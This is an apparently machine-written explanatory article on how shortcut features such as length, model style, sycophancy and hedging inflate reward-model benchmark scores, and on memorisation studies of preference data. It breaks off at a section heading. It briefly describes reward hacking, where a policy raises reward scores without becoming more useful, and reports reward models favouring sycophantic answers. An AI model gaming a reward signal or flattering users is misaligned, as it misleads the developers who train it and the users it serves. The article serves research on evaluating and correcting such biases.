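# Shortcut features in reward model benchmarks and the design of out-of-distribution evaluations

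## Reward models, preference data and how benchmarks score them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers of chat models fit reward models to human judgements, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and then use the scores to train the chat models. To check a reward model, they run it on a benchmark, which is a set of prompts that each come with better and worse responses. A high benchmark score is evidence that the model can tell good responses from bad ones, but the evidence is weaker when the good and bad responses also differ in something other than quality.

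Suppose a prompt asks how many days February had in 1900. A response from a strong language model explains that the month had 28 days, since a century year is a leap year only when it is divisible by 400. A response from a much weaker model just says 29. People choose the explanation, and a reward model that scores it higher gets the pair right. The reward model may have learned the calendar rule, or it may give higher scores to longer text or to phrasing typical of a model whose answers people nearly always chose in the training data. The benchmark records the same success either way. If the long response argued for 29 days and the short one said 28, a reward model that relied on length or phrasing would pick the wrong answer.

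Some benchmark pairs set a response from a strong model against one from a far weaker model. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) presents RewardBench as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. One RewardBench subset has 100 prompts and compares responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B.

### What a reward model is for

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference data by showing people a prompt with several responses and asking which they like best. Each comparison yields one or more preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a response labelled chosen and a response labelled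 rejected, and developers train the reward model on these pairs. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The other main use, best-of-N sampling, needs no further training. The policy generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2* that developers also use reward models to filter training data.

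In each of these uses, the score stands in for a human judgement. RLHF pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score, so if longer responses score higher, the policy's responses grow longer. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses the standard term "reward hacking" for this result, where the policy's output earns high scores without being more useful to readers. It therefore matters why a reward model ranks a pair correctly.

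### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers attach a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score r. What remains is to connect scores with choices, and for this most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as p = e^r lets the scores take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) then gives the form in general use:

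P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimising the average, over all pairs, of the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The score gap is 0.8, the probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Had people chosen the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another.

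The loss never reaches zero, and it goes on falling after the pair is already right:

| Score gap | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | yes |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | yes |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | yes |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | yes |

Widening the gap on any one pair soon yields little further reduction in loss, and a wrongly ranked pair affects training more than an easy one. But easy pairs can have a larger combined effect if there are many of them. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs are ranked correctly with a gap of 2 and ten are ranked wrongly with a gap of −0.5. Widening the 90 gaps from 2 to 4 corrects no errors but lowers the total loss by 9.8, compared with 5.0 for correcting all ten wrong pairs by moving their gaps to +0.5. A model can therefore learn a feature that merely widens the gap on easy pairs,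 even if it corrects no errors. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that this mechanism explains part of what their reward models memorised.

### Accuracy and chance levels

Benchmarks mostly ignore the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 6. Random scoring would average 50%.

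Best-of-4 accuracy uses prompts with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct response highest. Random scoring succeeds on 25% of items, compared with 50% for pairs. Malik and colleagues adopted this format partly because the lower baseline leaves more room between random scoring and a good model. Best-of-4 accuracy cannot be calculated from pairwise accuracy alone. The correct response must win three comparisons, and at 80% pairwise accuracy, three independent wins would happen 51% of the time. However, the comparisons are not independent, because the same correct response takes part in all three. For random scoring, independence would predict a success rate of 12.5% instead of the actual 25%.

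People disagree about which response is better, so Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%. A reward model that scores 65% on such data may have little room to improve. For most of RewardBench, they instead chose pairs in which one response is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so 100% is a fair target.

Scores below chance are also informative. In RewardBench's 2024 results, Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on ordinary chat pairs but 31.3% on an adversarial subset in which the rejected response answers a slightly different prompt. If these pairs were merely difficult, the model should score near 50%. The lower score suggests that some feature that helps the model on ordinary pairs leads it to prefer the wrong response on these. The score alone cannot identify that feature, and the pairs come from a collection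 designed to fool automatic judges.

### Two preference datasets

Two public datasets differ in the respects that matter for this problem, namely who gave the preferences and which response models (the language models that wrote the responses) appear in the data.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023. About 1,400 of them held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics and were encouraged to bring up values and controversies. In the first turn, a participant rates up to four responses, each from a different model, on a slider that records a value from 1 to 100. The model with the highest rating continues the conversation, and in every later turn the participant rates two responses from that model. The user margin is the difference between the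 participant's ratings of the chosen and rejected responses. It describes the person and is easy to confuse with the score gap, which describes the reward model.

Verhoeven and colleagues extracted 57,900 preference pairs from PRISM. Since a later turn can supply only one pair, roughly two thirds of the total must come from first turns, where different models compete. On those pairs, a reward model can do better by recognising each model's style. Kirk and colleagues tried to prevent another shortcut, response length, by instructing the models to use 50 words or fewer. Longer responses still tended to get higher ratings, but length, formatting and refusals together explained only about 6% of the variation.

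Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, took the opposite approach and used one model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write every response in Community Alignment. Its 3,603 annotators, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, made 233,319 comparisons and saw four responses in each turn. To vary the responses, the researchers prompted the model to write several at once that "represent diverse values". The first turn mixes three of these with one default response, which the researchers told the model to keep brief. Responses from a single model therefore don't necessarily share a style, and the default response may well be recognisable.

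Annotators pick their favourite of four responses and leave the other three unranked, so each turn yields three pairs with the same chosen response. Recruitment ran in two waves, in April and May 2025 and in September and October 2025. The second wave targeted groups that were under-represented in the first, so recruitment date is correlated with the groups annotators belong to.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
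|---|---|---|
| People giving preferences | about 1,400 in conversations | 3,603 |
| Response models | 21 | 1 |
| First turn | up to 4 responses, from different models | 4 responses, same model |
| Later turns | 2 responses, from the model rated highest | 4 responses, same model |
| Feedback | a rating from 1 to 100 for each response | one favourite out of four |
| Pairs used by Verhoeven and colleagues | 57,900 | 137,000 (English-language subset) |

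### Random splits, and what "out of distribution" means

The usual way to test a reward model on such data is to split the preference pairs at random, train on perhaps 80% and test on the rest. No test pair appears in training, which guards against simple memorisation of the pairs, but nearly everything else about the test pairs does, including their annotators and the models that wrote the responses. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If each comparison has an 80% chance of going into training, the probability that all 67 do is 0.8 to the power 67, or about three in ten million, so in practice every annotator with that many comparisons appears in both the training and test sets. Each of PRISM's 21 response models does too, since together they have tens of thousands of pairs.

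The overlap can extend to individual responses. The three pairs from one Community Alignment turn share the same chosen response, and a random 80/20 split of pairs puts them in both the training and test sets for 48% of turns. For those turns, the test set includes a response that the reward model was trained to score highly.

A test set drawn this way is in-distribution, meaning it comes from the same source as the training data. It is a valid measure of how well the reward model would judge more pairs from the same people and the same response models. An out-of-distribution test set comes from a source that differs in some respect, which has to be stated for the term to mean much. For example, if new annotators judge Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct again, the test set is out-of-distribution in users but in-distribution in response models. One way to build an out-of-distribution test set is to hold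 out a group of users or response models from training entirely. Verhoeven and colleagues held out whole users when they measured memorisation, so that no one's preferences could leak from training into testing. They used ordinary pair-level splits wherever else they needed held-out data.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts preference in the training data without causing it, so it may not predict preference in other data. For example, suppose every cow in an image classifier's training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. The classifier can label all of them correctly from the ground alone, and it will do equally well on a test set drawn at random from the same photographs, but it will mislabel a cow on a beach.

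The identity of the response model can act as a shortcut feature. PRISM's participants respond to what a text offers them, but a reward model trained on their choices can learn that a certain style tends to win. How well that rule generalises depends on the data it was learned from. Kirk and colleagues compared their participants' ranking of models with one they computed by the same method from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between responses. The GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr 7B did significantly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the prompts, the people or the incentives may explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a reward model that had learned from PRISM to favour Zephyr 7B's style would be applying a misleading rule on Chatbot Arena.

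User traits are a less direct shortcut. The same person sees both responses in a pair, so knowing who that person is cannot by itself show which one was chosen. A reward model takes only text as input, but the wording or subject of the prompt may hint at who wrote it, and the model can then favour the kind of response that group of users tended to choose.

Length is harder to classify because it can be a fair guide to preference for one set of prompts and a shortcut for another. Some readers want a fuller answer, and they prefer a longer response partly because of its length or the detail that comes with it. But when a prompt asks for a single word, extra length makes the response worse.

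## How a shortcut raises a benchmark score

A shortcut feature raises a benchmark score when it correlates with preference in both the training pairs and the test pairs. The reward model learns to rely on the feature during training, and relying on it then helps the model choose the preferred response on the test. A random split of one dataset into training and test pairs usually preserves the correlation in both sets.

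Suppose that in every training pair exactly one response contains a bulleted list, and that people chose the response with the list in 80% of pairs. A reward model that could detect nothing else would add some bonus w to the score of any response with a list. Its average Bradley-Terry loss would be

0.8 · ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.2 · ln(1 + e^w)

The average loss is smallest where sigmoid(w) = 0.8, which gives w = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. This bonus cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.50. The calculation gives the same bonus whether people like lists or the better response models happen to use them. A real reward model has the whole text as input, so the size of its bonus also depends on what else it has learned.

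On test pairs with the same 80% pattern, this reward model reaches 80% accuracy without using the content. The size of the bonus does not affect pairwise accuracy. If people had chosen the list in only 55% of training pairs, the bonus would shrink to 0.20, but the reward model would still score the list higher in every pair where the responses were otherwise tied.

### Splitting accuracy in two

Most reward models respond to both content and shortcuts. To separate the two, let q be the share of test pairs in which the shortcut favours the chosen response, a the accuracy on those pairs, and v the accuracy on the rest. Then

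accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·v

This is a weighted average, so it holds for any reward model and any feature. For example, a hypothetical reward model with a = 0.95 and v = 0.30 scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82% on a benchmark with q = 0.8, 62.5% at q = 0.5, and 43% at q = 0.2.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how well the reward model judges content, which the formula can't provide. If the part of the score gap due to content follows the same normal distribution in both groups of pairs, and the shortcut shifts the gap up or down by a fixed amount, then accuracies of 95% and 30% imply that content alone would rank 71% of pairs correctly. The shift would be nearly twice as large as the average gap due to content.

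| q | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy from content alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 71% |

At q = 0.8, the shortcut adds 11 points without any improvement in judgement. It stops helping once q falls below about 0.63. A developer who compared the two reward models on the q = 0.8 benchmark would pick the one with the shortcut, even though it would do worse than the other on data where the feature was evenly split.

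The difference a − v, here 65 points, measures how strongly accuracy depends on the shortcut. Benchmarks usually publish only overall accuracy, and a reward model with a = v = 0.82 would also score 82%.

### Strong models against weak ones

A benchmark needs pairs in which one response is clearly better, and an easy way to get them is to pair a strong model's response with a weak model's. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) warn in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can then succeed by recognising the strong model's style, so they have one model write both responses in most of their pairs. When the strong model wrote every chosen response, q = 1 for any feature that identifies that model, so the formula reduces to accuracy = a and the benchmark has no pairs on which to measure v.

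RewardBench, from 2024, shows how mixed a benchmark can be in this respect. Lambert and colleagues list the origin of the responses in each subset:

| Subset | Pairs | Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 |
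| MT Bench (three subsets) | 105 | many models, higher rating | many models, lower rating |
| LLMBar (five subsets) | 419 | mixed | mixed, often close in style |
| Refusals (two subsets) | 200 | GPT-3.5 | Dolphin-2.0-Mistral-7B |
| XSTest (two subsets) | 404 | a shared pool of models | the same pool |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | mixed | mixed |
| PRM Math | 447 | human reference solutions | a fine-tuned GPT-4 |
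| HumanEvalPack (six subsets) | 984 | correct code | code with a bug |

Only the three AlpacaEval subsets always pair a response from a stronger general-purpose model with one from a weaker model. They contain 290 of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs but make up 81% of its Chat section. The source of a response also reveals its label in the refusal and PRM Math subsets. The AlpacaEval, refusal and PRM Math subsets together contain 937 pairs, or 31% of the benchmark.

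Lambert and colleagues addressed one shortcut in AlpacaEval Length by looking for two models of very different quality whose responses were about equally long, averaging 1,790 and 1,774 characters. This removes length as a clue on average but leaves every other trait of the two models in place. In the Hard subset, Tülu 2 DPO 70B wrote one response in each pair. It is a chat model whose own probabilities can serve as reward scores, and it also appears on the RewardBench leaderboard as a reward model, with 97.5% on Chat. It therefore scored its own writing against another model's in 95 of the 358 Chat pairs.

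The MT Bench subsets pair responses by rating, so neither the chosen nor the rejected responses all come from a single model. But in MT Bench Easy, only one of the eight models that supplied rejected responses, Vicuna 7B, also supplied chosen ones. In MT Bench Hard, where the ratings are closer, 15 of the 20 models that supplied rejected responses also supplied chosen ones. It is hard to get a large difference in quality without drawing the chosen and rejected responses from largely different sets of models.

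Each pair in PRM Math sets a correct solution written by a person against an incorrect one generated by a model. According to *AceMath* (2024), the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, which may partly explain why accuracy on these pairs exceeds 95%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Kim and colleagues, who built a later benchmark called RewardMATH, also observed that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. A reward model that favours short responses can therefore score well on PRM Math, and this affects the overall score because PRM Math carries half the weight of RewardBench's Reasoning section.

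RewardMATH replaces the human solutions with GPT-4 rewrites and compares each with nine incorrect solutions. Most reward models score about 30% or lower. Much of the fall from 95% comes from the format, because a model with 87.5% accuracy on each comparison would get all nine right only 30% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

The XSTest subsets are better designed. Some of their prompts are harmful and should be refused, while others only sound harmful and should be answered, so a blanket preference for refusals helps on 154 pairs and hurts on 250. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 80.5% where refusal was right and 41.6% where it was wrong. With q = 154/404 = 0.38, the formula gives 56% for the two subsets combined. If the pair counts were swapped, the same scores would give 66%.

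Most leading reward models in the 2024 results scored far better on Chat than on Chat Hard, which contains the LLMBar pairs. A difference in difficulty could explain that gap, but not the result for Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which scored 57.3% on Chat and 70.2% on Chat Hard. Chat must contain some cue that most reward models pick up and this one doesn't, plausibly the style of the stronger models.

### Features that move reward scores

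Leaderboard comparisons like these do not identify the cue. A more direct method is to change one feature of a response and see whether the ranking changes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa.

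One test of length as a shortcut used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A Llama model solved each problem 100 times, and the test used one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that responded only to correctness would rank the correct solution higher equally often whether it was the original or the lengthened version.

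| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa scored at chance on solutions of ordinary length but ranked first of the five models when the correct solutions were long. A benchmark whose correct solutions were all wordy would therefore have ranked the model that was worst at judging arithmetic first. The four newer models scored between 7.5 and 25 points lower on the verbose solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long text, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect. A correct answer's length hardly justifies ranking a wrong answer above it, though readers may well dislike a 477-word answer to a school arithmetic problem.

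The sycophancy test uses only questions that a reward model gets right when the user offers no opinion, so its accuracy starts at 100%. The researchers then add a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models preferred it in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the suggested answer 99.6% of the time when it was correct and 58.3% of the time when it was wrong, so its accuracy with wrong suggestions was at most 41.7%. With these measured rates in place of the invented ones, the formula gives a benchmark score of at most 88% if users are right four times in five, 71% if they are right half the time, and 53% if they are right one time in five.

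To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer and left the wrong one unhedged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four sets of questions. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged correct answer above the confident wrong one on only 26.5% of the GSM8K multiple-choice items.

The order of the answer options also mattered, though the effect varied widely between models and subjects. When the options appeared as a list within a sentence, DeBERTa's accuracy on GSM8K was 37 points higher with the correct option last than with it first. The newer models generally did better with the correct option first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap was 24 points on GSM8K but zero on BigBench, a broad collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks. A benchmark that used only one of these sets would misrepresent this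 bias.

Model-specific style was harder to measure, because nobody can rewrite a response in another model's style and be sure the quality stays the same. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses from 24 language models and measured how probable each one was under a given model relative to the median of nine others. They correlated this relative probability with the reward scores. The absolute correlations, averaged over ten language models, were between 0.08 and 0.12, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses. The largest correlation was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models gave higher scores to text in that style.

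A correlation cannot rule out that text resembling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's is better. But on the same responses, the style of Llama-2-7B-chat had a correlation of −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's scores and +0.16 with DeBERTa's. Quality cannot account for both signs, so at least one of these reward models responds to something other than quality.

### Bias features and human choices

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people who judged the same altered responses. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite responses to 100 queries to add the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it, so both versions carry whatever side effects machine rewriting has. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

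People mildly disliked the added features, while a strong reward model's scores tended to go up with them. The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with the model's. The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, which the researchers call miscalibration. People picked the lengthened response 34% of the time, compared with 60% for the reward models.

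The difference seems to come partly from the training data, a public collection of preference pairs used for all four reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one response was structured as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The loss turns such imbalances into a bonus for the feature, and even the small bonus for jargon could decide between two responses that would otherwise score about the same. Length fits this explanation less well. Its relation to human choices in the training sample was about the same as on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly picked the shorter version. A simple surplus of long chosen responses is therefore unlikely to be the cause. The reward models may have picked up the preference for length from other features that go with it, or from the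 language models they started out as.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias with more training data. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference label. This gave the reward model examples in which the feature went with rejection. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often reward models and people picked the altered response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores stayed essentially the same, dropping about 0.9% when the researchers corrected length, jargon and vagueness together.

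With 100 pairs per feature, only the improvements on jargon and vagueness are clear. Miscalibration fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, though the researchers themselves judged vagueness. It fell by 3 points for length, with a 95% interval from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 11, and rose by about four or five points for structure and sycophancy, also within the margin of error.

Fein and colleagues found much the same on the newer RewardBench 2. They located a direction in each reward model's internal state that separates long solutions from short ones, and removed it before the final layer computed the score. On the verbose maths solutions, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about what it merits without the length shortcut, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

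Both groups report the steady benchmark score as good news, since it means the correction did little damage elsewhere. It also means the benchmark could not have revealed the bias. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have had no reason to prefer the corrected reward model, and might have discarded it because of the 0.9% loss.

Under the formula, a score can stay the same while reliance on a shortcut falls. Suppose q = 0.8, a = 0.95 and v = 0.30 again, and a correction lowers a to 0.90 and raises v to 0.50. Accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 82%, although the difference between a and v has shrunk from 65 points to 40. Because the benchmark has four times as many pairs that agree with the shortcut, each point lost on them cancels four points gained on the others. A simpler possible explanation for an unchanged score is that the feature affects few benchmark pairs. Telling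 the two explanations apart requires separate figures for a and v.

### When a correlate becomes a fault

Not every correlate of preference is a flaw. Better models write better responses. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 97.7% and Alpaca 7B had 26.5%, so someone who knew only which of the two wrote each response would be right to pick GPT-4 Turbo's. Length can also be a fair guide when readers want detail. Since a reward model's task is to predict preference, it seems odd to call it a flaw when the model uses whatever predicts preference well.

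The results for list structure support this objection. The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They disagreed with the human majority only 12.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the five features. After the researchers trained the models to resist structure, disagreement rose to 17.3%. The rise is within the margin of error, but the models had little bias to correct, so the training was more likely to do harm than good.

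Structure and jargon differ in how people react when the feature changes and the content stays the same. People liked the added structure, so structure is one of the causes of their preference and a reward model ought to respond to it. They picked the version with added jargon only 21% of the time, while the reward models picked it 47.5% of the time. A reward model's response to a correlate is a fault when changing the correlate shifts the model's choices more than people's, or in a different direction. By this standard, responding too little to a feature that people care about can also be a fault.

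The standard must account for the rest of the response. Most people would rather read a direct correct answer than a hedged one, so a small penalty for hedging is reasonable. Fein and colleagues propose ranking a direct correct answer first, then a correct but hedged one, then a wrong but hedged one, and a confident wrong answer last. The penalty is a fault when it pushes a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. When answers can be checked, this gives a clear test without human judges, though it assumes that people put correctness first.

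The standard is hard to apply because rewriting a response seldom changes only one thing. For the length test, GPT-4o was instructed to make a response longer and change nothing else, which in practice means padding it. People disliked the padded versions, but this does not show that they dislike long answers, since an answer usually gets longer by including more information. The result shows that a reward model should not give credit for padding, but not how much credit it should give for length that comes with extra information.

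Authorship fails the test more clearly. People who compare two texts without knowing who wrote them respond only to the text. Authorship can still be a sensible clue when a reward model compares responses from many models and cannot check their content, but developers mostly use reward models in other conditions. In best-of-N sampling, all the candidates come from one policy, so recognising the author cannot help choose between them. In RLHF, the policy can learn a stronger model's style without its knowledge, in which case training itself breaks the link between style and quality. A reward model that has learned only to recognise GPT-4 Turbo could score 100% on AlpacaEval Easy and be no better than chance at choosing between two GPT-4 Turbo responses.

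## Measuring what a reward model memorises

Rewriting a response shows how a trained reward model reacts to a feature, but not what the model learned from a particular training pair. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven and colleagues studied this by training the same kind of reward model many times on different parts of the data. For each preference pair in PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, they compared models that had trained on the pair with models that had not. They know of no earlier work on memorisation in reward models.

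### Three numbers for each preference pair

The two scores in a pair give a probability, through the Bradley-Terry formula, that people prefer the chosen response. Training memorisation (TM) is the mean of this probability over the reward models that had the pair in their training data. Test generalisation (TG) is the mean over the reward models that did not. Counterfactual memorisation (CM) is the difference:

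CM = TM − TG

Suppose reward models trained on a pair give the correct preference a mean probability of 0.95, and those not trained on it give 0.30. Then CM = 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The rest of the data leads models to favour the wrong response, and only training on this pair corrects that.

CM alone can mislead, because an easy pair and a pair that the reward models never learn can have almost the same value:

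| Hypothetical pair | TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, because other pairs teach the same preference | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Memorised | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Never learned, even with training | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A memorisation map distinguishes these cases by plotting each pair as a point, with TM on the horizontal axis and TG on the vertical. Easy pairs lie at the top right, unlearned pairs at the bottom left and memorised pairs at the bottom right.

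### Where the measure comes from

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduced the memorisation measure for classifiers, to explain why neural networks that fit even mislabelled images still do well on new ones. It defines the memorisation of an example's label as the probability that a model predicts the label after training on the whole dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example.

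Feldman's explanation rests on the "long tail" of rare cases in natural data. A collection of bird photographs may have thousands of pigeons and a single photograph of some rare species from an odd angle. The learner can't work out that photograph's label from the others. Memorising the label helps if similar photographs turn up later, but makes almost no difference if the photograph is a one-off. The learner can't tell which is true from one example, so to benefit from the useful rare examples it has to memorise the one-offs too. Feldman calculated the effect of not memorising for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the i-th most common kind having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples would be the only one of their kind, and a learner that fitted none of them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

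The argument holds only if the recorded label is the one most likely to be right. When a dataset has many similar examples, a learner can infer the correct label from them, and memorising a wrong label can do harm. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets. Both cautions apply to preference data, where people often disagree about which response is better.

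Leaving out one example at a time would require retraining the model for each example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained models on random subsets containing 70% of the data, so that every example was present for some models and absent for others. They could then use the same set of models to estimate memorisation for every example. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, were the first to test the theory empirically on language tasks, using influence functions, which estimate an example's effect without retraining.

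Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "counterfactual memorisation" in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each dataset, they trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of the documents. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65 for counterfactual memorisation, while two nearly identical stock-option reports scored about 0.04. The models had learned the reports' template well, but the data contained so many other copies of it that leaving one out changed little.

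The same reasoning applies to shortcut features. If thousands of pairs teach a reward model that one response model usually wins, removing a single pair will not change what it learns. Pairs that agree with the shortcut will have high TM, high TG and a CM near zero. The shortcut shows up in the pairs that contradict it, where TG is low and the reward model must train on each exception to learn it.

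*Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) presents the first map of this kind that Verhoeven and colleagues build on, covering five million sentences paired with their translations. One sentence with a high CM for some languages was "We need a viable suspect", which the German translation shortened to "We need a suspect". A model can hardly guess that the translator would leave out "viable" unless it has seen that pair in training. Removing examples with high CM generally damaged translation quality most, although models trained on such examples were also more likely to produce nonsense when the researchers slightly changed those sentences. A high CM therefore does not prove that something has gone wrong.

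### Twenty-five reward models per dataset

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each dataset. They held all of each user's pairs out of five runs and included them in the other 20. They also searched for an arrangement in which no two users were held out together more than three times, to keep the effect of removing one user separate from the effect of removing another.

An average user supplied about 41 pairs in PRISM and 178 in the Community Alignment subset. A reward model trained without one of a user's pairs is also trained without everything else that user chose and wrote. A CM of 0.65 could therefore mean that the model memorised the pair, or that it learned something about the user from the other pairs. The researchers consider serious confusion between the two unlikely because CM varies far more within users than between them.

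Every reward model started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, here 22.5 million parameters or about 2% of the total. They trained the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) to write the chosen responses, then for three epochs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Earlier studies cited in the paper mostly found that low-rank adaptation memorises less than full training does at equal performance, so full training might produce higher CM.

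Training for three epochs, by contrast, probably makes the CM values overstate how much a developer's reward model would memorise. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and had dropped to 63% and 69% by the end of the third. A developer would normally stop at the best accuracy, but the researchers deliberately kept training, as Dankers and colleagues had, to make memorisation easier to study. Because the CM values come from this longer training, we cannot tell from them whether the same features would matter most after one epoch.

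Five held-out runs also make for a noisy estimate. If the probability for a pair varies equally from run to run with and without the pair in training, the standard error of its CM is that run-to-run variation multiplied by √(1/runs with + 1/runs without):

| Data | Models trained | Runs with the example | Runs without it | Standard error as a share of run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 2,000 | about 1,400 | about 600 | 5% |
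| Web and news text | 400 | about 100 | about 300 | 12% |
| Translations | 40 | about 20 | about 20 | 32% |
| Preference pairs, 1B reward model | 25 | 20 | 5 | 50% |
| Preference pairs, 3B reward model | 10 | 8 | 2 | 79% |

If the probability for a pair had a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, its CM would have a standard error of 0.1. That error is large for judging an individual pair, but it matters less for averages over thousands of pairs, which is how the paper mostly uses CM.

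A smaller check on PRISM used a reward model with three billion parameters. This model had slightly higher TM and CM than the 1B model, its values correlated strongly with the 1B model's, and the same groups of features predicted CM. The findings are therefore less likely to depend on model size between 1B and 3B parameters, though developers often build reward models on much larger language models.

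On both maps, most pairs lie near the top right corner, with high TM and high TG. Pairs with high CM are rare, and the few with negative CM are probably noise.

### From memorisation scores to features

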